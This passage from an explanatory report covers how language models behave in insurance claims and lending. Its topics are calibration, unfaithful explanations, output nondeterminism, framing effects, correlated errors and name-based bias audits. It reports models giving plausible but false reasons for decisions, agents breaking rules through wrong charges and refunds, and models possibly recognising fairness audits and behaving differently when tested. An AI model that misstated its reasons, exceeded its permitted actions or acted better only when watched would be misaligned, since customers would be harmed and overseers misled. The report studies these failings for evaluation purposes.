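Model A's confidence exactly matches its average accuracy but doesn't show which 20 claims it got wrong. The insurer would have to choose claims for review at random, and would find about four of the errors. Model B is equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but reviewing the same number of claims would find 16 errors. The AUC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting as half.

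Model C is badly overconfident, since it reports 97% confidence in 20 decisions that are all wrong. It is still the most useful of the three for choosing what to review, because the insurer can catch these errors by sending staff only the claims below 98%. To find that cut-off, the insurer must first check a sample of decisions against the correct outcomes. Anyone who took the 97% at face value would leave all 20 errors in place.

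An average can therefore hide the problem. If an insurer asks whether Model A is "well calibrated", the supplier could truthfully say yes. But a rule that lets a model decide alone only when its confidence is above 90% needs both properties. The rule would send all of Model A's claims to staff, which is safe but saves no work, and it would let all of Model C's errors through.

Some evidence suggests that later stages of training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in current models. But they do show that training can make a model more useful in conversation while making its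 probabilities less trustworthy.

The wording of an answer is an even weaker guide to whether the decision is sound. "Your policy clearly excludes this loss" gives no probability, and the model may have used "clearly" because letters about exclusions often do. Asking the model for a percentage makes its confidence easier to test, but the percentage is also generated text. Someone has to compare the model's answers with outcomes to find out whether those marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. An insurer can do this within weeks by having experts re-examine a sample of claims, while a lender may have to wait a year or more to see who repays.

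### Why a plausible reason can be a false explanation

A refused applicant or a supervising underwriter will often want to know why the model made its decision. Suppose the model refuses a loan and gives the reason as "debts are high relative to income". Anyone can use the applicant's file to check whether the debts are high, but not whether they caused the refusal.

Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, when it was in fact reacting to the applicant's occupation. The debts are real and relevant to credit risk, so a manager who read the explanation would see nothing wrong with it. But the applicant might spend a year paying off the debts, apply again and get the same refusal. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, so a false explanation can also become a legal problem.

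The lender can test the explanation by submitting the same application with lower debts and checking whether the decision changes. If lowering the debts does not change the decision but changing the occupation reverses it, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete.

Models can produce false explanations without any intent to deceive. A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing from what is already there. Its training text contains many accounts of why lenders refuse loans, and most mention debts, income or late payments. A model that has just produced a refusal can draw on these accounts to write a convincing reason, with no record of what influenced the refusal.

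If the model gives its decision before its explanation, the explanation cannot have contributed to the decision. Step-by-step reasoning written before the decision could influence it, but the model may still be following a cue in the file that does not appear in its written reasoning.

### What a credit study found when it checked the reasons

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, the October 2025 study of small open models, compared the models' explanations of loan risk with measurements of what influenced their estimates. It tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, along with LightGBM, a fitted classifier made of decision trees. Each model received 21 facts about a Lending Club loan and estimated the probability of full repayment.

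The researchers measured each fact's influence with a method called SHAP. It replaces some of the facts about a borrower with typical values, measures how the predicted probability changes, and averages each fact's effect over several orders of replacement. This took about 440 model calls per loan, so the researchers limited it to 250 loans, or about 110,000 calls for each language model.

The table shows the average influence of five of the facts, where 0.01 is roughly one percentage point of predicted probability. Grade and sub-grade are Lending Club's own risk ratings.

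| Fact | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Length of the loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

The language models relied on sensible facts but weighted them differently from the classifier, LightGBM. Loan length was the third most influential fact for LightGBM but had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen. If Qwen had given a five-year term as its reason for rating a borrower as risky, the reason would have sounded plausible even though the term had barely affected the estimate.

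The researchers then asked the language models whether each fact would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They report how the answers compared with the measured influence of two facts. For sub-grade, all three models' answers matched the measurements. All three also answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio hurts an application. That matched the measurements for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's repayment estimates tended to rise when the ratio was high, contrary to its answer.

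The models' accounts therefore matched the measurements in five of these six comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates the detailed results when it says that the explanations "often fail to align" with measured influence. The results show that a model can be wrong about how a basic measure of credit risk influences it, but not how often this happens.

The comparison was also easy because it concerned only the direction of each effect, which a model can get right by knowing that debt is generally bad. To explain a particular refusal, the model would have to identify which of 21 facts mattered most for that borrower. The question about direction did not include a borrower's details, so the answers were closer to general opinions about lending than to accounts of a decision. The researchers did ask for a short explanation with each estimate, but the required format put the probability first.

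SHAP only estimates each fact's influence. Because it swaps facts separately, it can create impossible borrowers, such as one with grade A and sub-grade F3. A language model may give odd outputs for such a file, and these outputs may account for some of the measured influence, possibly including Gemma's mismatch. The three models are also small and date from 2024.

General knowledge about lending can conflict with a lender's data. All three language models treated a high interest rate as a bad sign, which makes sense because lenders charge risky borrowers more. In LightGBM, a high rate slightly raised the predicted chance of repayment, possibly because the sub-grade already captured most of the risk and the rate carried some other information. An underwriter would probably find the language models' treatment of the rate more persuasive, although LightGBM predicted repayment better.

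### Other evidence on written reasoning

The credit study builds on research into other tasks. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer can misrepresent why they gave it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues (2025) asked models for counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change for the answer to be different. The models had trouble working out how one change would affect the rest of a case. This weakness matters in lending, where "you would have qualified with $5,000 less debt" is among the most useful things a refused applicant can learn.

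*InsClaimBench* and *CliniCARE-Bench* provide indirect evidence about newer models. In both, models sometimes got either the verdict or the steps behind it right, but not both. A reviewer who finds the reasoning sound therefore cannot assume that the verdict is sound too. Neither benchmark measured whether a model's stated reasons actually caused its answers.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. If a model lists the policy clauses it relied on and shows how it calculated the payout, an adjuster can check that the clauses exist and apply, and that the arithmetic is right. The adjuster can assess this reasoning as they would a lawyer's submission, without believing that it describes how the model reached its answer. This works better for claims, where an argument from the policy can fully justify the result, than for loans, where the result is a prediction.

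### People rationalise, and newer models guess less

Some people reply that human decision-makers are no better, and they are right that human explanations shouldn't be treated as the standard of truth. A loan officer may dislike an applicant's manner, refuse the loan and sincerely blame the applicant's low savings. But a model is easier to examine than the officer in one respect. A lender can submit the same application hundreds of times with one fact changed, as in the credit study, while an officer would notice the repetition and remember the earlier answer.

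That reply has limits, because the alternative to a language model is often other software rather than a person. Lenders already use logistic regression and rules engines. With logistic regression, a lender can calculate exactly how much each fact raised or lowered an applicant's score, and a rules engine can record which rule led to a refusal. A lender that replaced either with a language model would exchange an exact account of the calculation for a merely plausible one. An insurer that used a language model in place of an adjuster's judgment on a complicated claim would lose less.

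If one loan officer misdescribes their reasons, the problem affects only that officer's files, and colleagues may decide similar cases differently. But a lender that uses one model for every application may send the same misleading explanation to thousands of people.

There is good evidence that models have become better at recognising what they do not know. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026 the best score on the original test was 44. Artificial Analysis reported that month that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was modestly higher. The drop was larger for Google's models, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on the later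 version of the test.

The change of version probably explains little of this, at least for OpenAI's model, since GPT-6 Astra scored 51% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. The large differences between current models suggest that developers can reduce frequent guessing, and that a company can largely avoid it by choosing its model carefully.

This progress is limited to whether a model declines to answer questions of fact. It does not show that the percentages a model attaches to claims or loans are accurate, or that the model is more confident in its good decisions than in its bad ones. It also does not show that the model's explanations have become more truthful, since a model could learn to decline every question it cannot answer and still give the wrong reason for refusing a loan.

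The improvement has not been steady either. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate was 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test, even though the newer model scored five points higher on the firm's overall index. An insurer that measured GPT-6 Astra's guessing in October would have had to repeat the test after upgrading to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

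## Does the same case get the same decision twice?

Models usually give the same case the same decision, but there are enough exceptions to matter. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked three models for recommendations on high-stakes choices. When they repeated a question word for word, the recommendation changed in about 7% of comparisons. When they stated the same odds as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success, it changed in about 34%.

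Because of this variation, two customers with the same claim may get different answers, and a refused applicant may succeed by sending the same form again. It also makes a disputed decision hard to investigate, because processing the same case again may not reproduce the decision.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random. Suppose the model has written "This loss is" and gives "covered" a probability of 60% and "excluded" 40%. It will write "excluded" in about two runs out of five. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the model should write "covered" every time.

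Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, because the probabilities can shift slightly between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

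A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Running the same batch twice would give the same result, but a company that shares a server with others can't control how busy the server is. The same insurance claim may therefore get slightly different probabilities on a quiet night and a busy morning.

Most of these differences are too small to change a word, but one can do so when two words are almost equally likely. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model completing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, and a tiny rounding difference reverses the order. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so the two answers can end up very different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*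 found that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early difference can redirect a long chain of reasoning. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts in 1,000 identical runs.

Engineers can fix the order of the additions whatever the batch size, but this slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version of the method. A company that buys access to a model over the internet can use this method only if the provider offers it.

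Decisions can also vary because the model's input changes, which neither temperature zero nor exact arithmetic prevents. Two customers can make the same request in different words, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". A database may return the same facts in a different order after an upgrade, or a search tool may reorder the same policy pages. The order of candidates in the input can also affect the model's choice, which complicates tests for bias. The same risk can appear in a file as a 90% chance of repayment or a 10% chance of default.

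The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier that helps them notice system changes. Unless a lender records such an identifier, it may investigate a refusal from March by unknowingly testing a different model.

Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output is the wrong goal because it hides how uncertain a model is. At temperature zero, a model that gives "covered" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% both write "covered" every time. The objection is a good one for testing, where repeated random runs can show which files are close calls. It is weaker for the actual decision, since a customer gains nothing from a randomly drawn answer. A company can sample many answers to find the close calls and still issue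 decisions by a fixed procedure.

### The Princeton reliability tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the broadest study of repeatability, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For customer service, they used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known faults. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps.

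Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then ran the tasks again with changes. They gave each task five paraphrased instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and renamed, reordered or reformatted the data the tools returned. They scored the agents on four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

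| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing changes? | Compared results, actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Divided accuracy after a change by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Compared stated confidence with results |
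| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how harmful are the breaches? | Had a language model read each conversation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

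(2p − 1)²

and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. With three successes out of five it would score only 0.04. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, because it is perfectly consistent. The score therefore means little without the accuracy beside it, whereas pass^k rewards only repeated success.

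Even with a score of 0.36, two attempts at the same request can end the same way 68% of the time, if the agent's true chance of success is 80% (0.8² + 0.2²). In the other 32% of cases, one customer gets the right result and another with the same request does not.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but several did noticeably worse after a harmless change of wording, particularly on GAIA.

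Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give detailed scores for an older and a newer OpenAI model on the airline tasks:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Share of accuracy kept after paraphrasing | 87% | 100% |
| Share of accuracy kept after format changes | 89% | 92% |
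| AUC of its confidence | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency hardly changed. The scores fit three runs per task rather than the five described in the paper. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.2 always failed seven or eight of the 26 tasks and had mixed results on six. GPT-5.5 always failed only two or three, but still had mixed results on five. The newer model could do some tasks that the older one always failed, which raised accuracy without making outcomes much more consistent. With so few tasks this is only an illustration, but it shows how a large gain in accuracy can leave customers with nearly as much inconsistency.

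Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model. The newest models broke fewer rules overall, and severe breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds are still a problem for a service department, because a refund moves money as soon as the agent issues it.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept some critics' point that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent. Their evidence has limits. They used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. They ran the agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they would be at the higher settings some companies use. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in the study.

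### Identical wording and identical decisions

In a November 2025 study, Khatchadourian and Franco tested how consistently five models performed three finance tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing structured summaries for clients, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each task 16 times under each condition.

At temperature zero, the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B wrote identical text in all 16 runs of every task. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in only two of 16 runs (12.5%). Llama-3.3-70B, which is between them in size, was consistent in 75% of runs on the questions about filings and 100% on the other two tasks. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that financial companies should use small models for regulated work.

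The evidence is too thin to support such a broad rule. With 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-OSS-120B runs from 3.5% to 36%, and even a perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of about 81%. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite. The main measure also counted two texts as different if a single character differed. "The flood exclusion applies, so we cannot pay" and "We cannot pay because the flood exclusion applies" would count as drift, although the customer gets the same decision for the same reason.

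Another IBM team compared answers instead of wording and found the opposite pattern, with the larger model more consistent than the smaller one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of asking models each multiple-choice question ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B chose the same answer at least nine times on 98% of general-knowledge questions. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 79%. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures were 94% and 50%.

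Size is therefore a poor guide to repeatability. The result depends on the task, the temperature, the software that runs the model and the definition of "the same". GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, the type most sensitive to rounding.

The 7% that Zhang and colleagues found is more relevant to customers, who need the same decision each time, because the study compared recommendations rather than texts. Even at temperature zero, models changed their recommendation between identical requests. Identical wording matters to an auditor who has to reproduce a letter exactly.

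### The same odds as a gain or a loss

Psychologists have known for decades that people judge a risk differently when they hear the chance of success rather than the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each had versions that stated the same odds differently, such as a 60% chance of a favourable outcome and a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on whether to go ahead.

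The answer changed between the two versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%), and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" when the question stated the chance of success to "no" when it stated the chance of failure. In another 681 cases, "yes" became "uncertain".

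These smaller changes could still change the outcome of a case. A lender might send "uncertain" applications to an underwriter and automatically refuse every "no". Describing an applicant as 30% likely to default, instead of 70% likely to repay, could then turn a human review into an automatic refusal. The study's scenarios were about people weighing their own choices, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real underwriting.

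All seven models showed the effect. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, changed its answer in 63% of comparisons. The other six changed theirs in 22% to 33%, including GPT-5 at 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 23%. When the models rated risk on a five-point scale, stating the chance of failure raised the rating by 0.54 points when success was 20% likely, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80% likely. If lending follows the same pattern, the wording will matter most for applicants who already look risky.

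A company that tests its system by submitting the same file twice would miss most of the inconsistency. In the test of three models, identical questions gave different answers in 7.1% of comparisons and reframed questions in 34.3%. When the researchers stated both probabilities in every question, the answer changed in only 6.7% of comparisons, about the same as for identical questions. Telling the models to work from the underlying probabilities only reduced the rate to 22.8%. A lender usually controls the template that describes an applicant, so it can include both figures, which makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more correct.

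### Stable attitudes to risk

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, from July 2026, is more favourable to the models. Sun, Min and colleagues gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and allocating investments. In each task, the participant rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action, from very cautious to very bold. The models faced identical conditions 30 times, with no memory of earlier trials.

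Most models usually made the same choice when they judged the risk to be about the same. On average across the three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice in 99.7% of such trials, DeepSeek V3.2 in 95.3% and GPT-5.2 in 87.7%. Grok 4 was the least consistent, at 80.3%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 88% but made its most common choice in only 70% of the investment trials.

Five of the six models also kept nearly the same place in the ranking from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. This suggests that a lender's choice of model partly determines how much risk it takes on. Replacing the model could make lending stricter or looser even if nobody changes the credit policy.

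These results are compatible with the framing effects because Sun and colleagues repeated the same conditions, while Zhang and colleagues changed how the question described them. A model can apply the same risk tolerance each time and still rate a case as riskier when the file mentions default.

### Underwriters disagree too

Human decision-makers are also inconsistent, and more so than their managers expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at a large insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters' quotes to differ by about 10% of their average, but the median difference was 55%. A difference of that size means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes about $16,700 for the same customer. Claims adjusters who valued the same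 claims differed by a median of 43%.

The audit's finding matters to any criticism of language models for inconsistency, but it can't be compared directly with the model tests. The audit compared prices set by different people, while the model tests mostly compared one system with itself on answers such as "yes" or "no". A 7% rate of changed recommendations therefore doesn't show that models are eight times as consistent as underwriters whose prices differed by 55%. A direct comparison, which neither the audit nor the model tests made, would have underwriters and a model each price the same files twice, then measure how much each one's own prices varied and how much they differed from the others'.

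Even so, an insurer that replaced dozens of underwriters with one model would probably treat similar customers more alike, because it would remove the differences between underwriters. A rules engine or a fitted classifier would have the same advantage, because it also applies one standard to everyone.

### When one model makes the same mistake everywhere

Consistency helps customers only if the decision is right. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

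mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose a group of underwriters quotes the right premium on average, but each quote typically misses by $3,000 in either direction. Suppose also that a model quotes $3,000 too little every time. The underwriters and the model have the same mean squared error, 9 million squared dollars, so they are equally bad by that measure.

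Over 1,000 policies, the model undercharges by a total of $3 million. If the underwriters' errors are independent, many of them offset each other, and their total is typically off by only about $95,000 (3,000 × √1,000). This protects the insurer from a loss that grows in proportion to the number of policies, but it doesn't help individual customers who paid too much, and overpriced policies may also lose sales.

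Suppose ten adjusters each handle 100 insurance claims that depend on an unusual exclusion. Each adjuster has an independent 10% chance of misreading the clause, and any adjuster who misreads it will wrongly deny all 100 claims. On average, 100 of the 1,000 claims are wrongly denied. A single model handling all 1,000 claims with the same 10% chance of misreading the clause also causes 100 wrongful denials on average, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. The model therefore has a 10% chance of wrongly denying every claim, while the chance that all ten adjusters do so is one in ten billion.

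The adjusters' mistake is also easier to notice. If one adjuster denies claims that nine colleagues would pay, a manager can see the conflict by comparing their files. The model makes the same mistake in all 1,000 denials, so a consistency check would not catch it.

Running the model again may not help either. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B got about 19% of general-knowledge questions wrong at a temperature of 0.3. It gave a wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 18% of all questions, so nearly all its errors recurred when the question was repeated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeatedly made mistakes on certain rules in *InsClaimBench*, which suggests that this also happens in insurance.

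EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, so several may end up using the same model. If one underwriter wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant can try another company, but this helps less if that company's model makes the same mistake. Choosing a different model may not fully solve the problem, because Sun and colleagues found that the six models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the 100 people did. Part of that difference could be due to sample size, since a group of six usually spans a narrower range than a group of 100.

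Human errors are not fully independent, because colleagues share training, manuals and managers. Once somebody finds an error that a model has repeated across claims, the insurer can correct the prompt or replace the model, then reopen every affected claim. This is easier than retraining dozens of adjusters with different habits, but the insurer must have kept the exact file the model was given for each claim, along with the prompt and the model version. Someone must also first recognise that a thousand matching decisions are wrong.

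## Do language models treat applicants equally?

A model that always gives the same file the same answer may still treat some people worse than others. In a large audit from September 2026, five models each made almost the same decisions about applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Other studies have found bigger differences when the model had to judge one detail of a file, or when customers used a dialect or spoke with an accent.

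### One loan file under two names

Correspondence audits, a method from labour economics, submit applications that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, usually the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, even though their résumés were otherwise identical.

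Suppose a lender gives a model a mortgage application from Emily Baker, who earns $90,000, has a credit score of 690 and wants to borrow $300,000. The lender then submits the same application under the name Lakisha Robinson. If the model approves Emily and refuses Lakisha, the name may be the reason, but one pair is weak evidence because models sometimes give different answers to identical applications.

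Auditors therefore submit many pairs and count those in which the two decisions differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the model approves only Emily in 60 and only Lakisha in 20. The approval gap is 4 percentage points ((60 − 20) ÷ 1,000), far more than chance would normally produce. If the model approved only Emily in 40 pairs and only Lakisha in 40, the gap would be zero, even though the decisions would still differ in 80 pairs.

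A model with a gap of zero treats identical files alike on average, but the lender may still approve Black and white applicants at different rates because their real files may differ. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) studied the US government's automated mortgage underwriting systems, which do not consider race. The systems still approved minority applicants less often than white applicants. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means, and such risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals.

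A system that ignores names and race would pass a correspondence audit perfectly, because changing the name would not affect its decisions. It could still have a disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. US rules on disparate impact changed in 2026. Language models can also have a disparate impact. For example, JevRisk's score depends heavily on the applicant's occupation, and some occupations employ far more people from one group than from another. A lender has to compare outcomes across groups of its real applicants to find such effects.

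### Early audits found opposite effects

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2.0 model on 70 kinds of decision, including approving a mortgage, paying an insurance claim and approving a refund. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts signalled race and sex only through names, the advantage for racial minorities was much smaller, and for Black people it was not statistically significant.

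Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, found penalties for Black applicants instead. They took real US mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. In the updated results, from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for riskier loans. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap by 60%.

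These figures come from prompts that stated the applicant's race, which a lender would not normally do. When only the name signalled race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. Both studies found smaller effects from names than from stated race, although the effects in one study went in the opposite direction to those in the other.

The two studies used different models, files and questions, so we can't tell which of these caused the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) note in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which compared 24,024 pairs of résumés per model, found that the direction also reversed between older and newer models. A result for one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor.

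### The September 2026 audit

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether an audit's result depends on how models are asked to assess applicants. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. The researchers looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage (deciding which emergency patients need care most urgently).

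The researchers presented 12 profiles in each area under 40 different names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

The main analysis had 36 planned comparisons between women and men, and between white applicants and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, in each area and format. Even if names had no effect, about two of the 36 would normally look significant by chance (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The researchers therefore applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of comparisons, and none of the 36 met it.

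The table shows four of the comparisons between Black and white applicants. A positive number favours Black applicants.

| Task | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |

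The lending result would be statistically significant on its own. It suggests a slight preference for Black applicants, equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in 22. The yes-or-no decisions showed no significant difference in any area.

The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by an average of 0.11 of a position, equivalent to one in nine first-listed applicants moving up a place. In standard deviations, that effect was 0.094, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. This difference is within the margin of error, so we can't be confident that order matters more. A company that asks a model to rank people can reduce the effect of order by shuffling the applications.

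An audit can easily go wrong, as one of the researchers' own follow-up experiments did. A flaw in how they assigned names to profiles put Black names on weaker applications more often than white names, so rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

### How much the September audit can rule out

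A weak test can miss real bias. To check whether theirs was too weak, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

In the hiring rankings, extra data ruled out a racial gap larger than about 0.05 of a position for Black applicants. The lending rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 of a position, about twice the largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark. A penalty as large as the charity one could therefore have gone unnoticed in lending. But lenders usually judge applications one at a time, so the ratings and yes-or-no decisions are more relevant to them.

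The audit used only names to signal race and sex, and some models may not have associated every name with the intended group. Twelve profiles per area also cover few of the situations a lender sees. A model might treat names equally in clear cases but not in borderline ones, as GPT-4 Turbo did to some extent in the mortgage study.

The profiles were synthetic, the prompts were very short, and four of the five models answered without extended reasoning. In a small experiment, the researchers turned reasoning on for two models, and the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This result provides no evidence that reasoning makes bias worse.

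### When models recognise the audit

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave more fairly in the test than with real customers. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by showing models the earlier requests and asking what the requests had been for.

The models always gave equal ranks to four copies of an application that differed only in a name that signalled race. When asked an open question afterwards, they described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests, and they always chose a fairness test when it was a multiple-choice option. However, they also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The equal ranks may therefore have nothing to do with race.

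The researchers also disguised the audit by attaching the names to applications of different quality. When asked the open question, the models described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests, and none of the requests with a single application. When given the multiple-choice question, they chose that description for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. Many models evidently chose this answer because it was offered.

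The disguised rankings and single applications are therefore the most informative parts of the audit, and neither showed a racial gap that met the stricter standard. This makes it less likely that the models treated applicants equally only because they detected the test, but it doesn't rule this out, because a model may detect a test without its output showing it. A lender's own audit will be more convincing if it mixes test files with ordinary ones and uses the same prompts as the live system.

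### Names that affect one step of a loan application

An audit of final decisions can miss unequal treatment earlier in the process. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions that mortgage loan officers ask about bank statements. In one experiment, they added deposits that were identical except for the sender's name and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 15.7% of deposits with English sender names and 74.0% of those with non-English names.

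Much of the difference came from names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, which the models flagged 92.4% of the time. When the researchers wrote the same names in Latin letters, as they normally appear on US bank statements, the rate fell to 52.9%. GPT-5.5 flagged 70% of the names in non-Latin scripts but none of them in Latin letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro still flagged 70% of the Chinese names in Latin letters.

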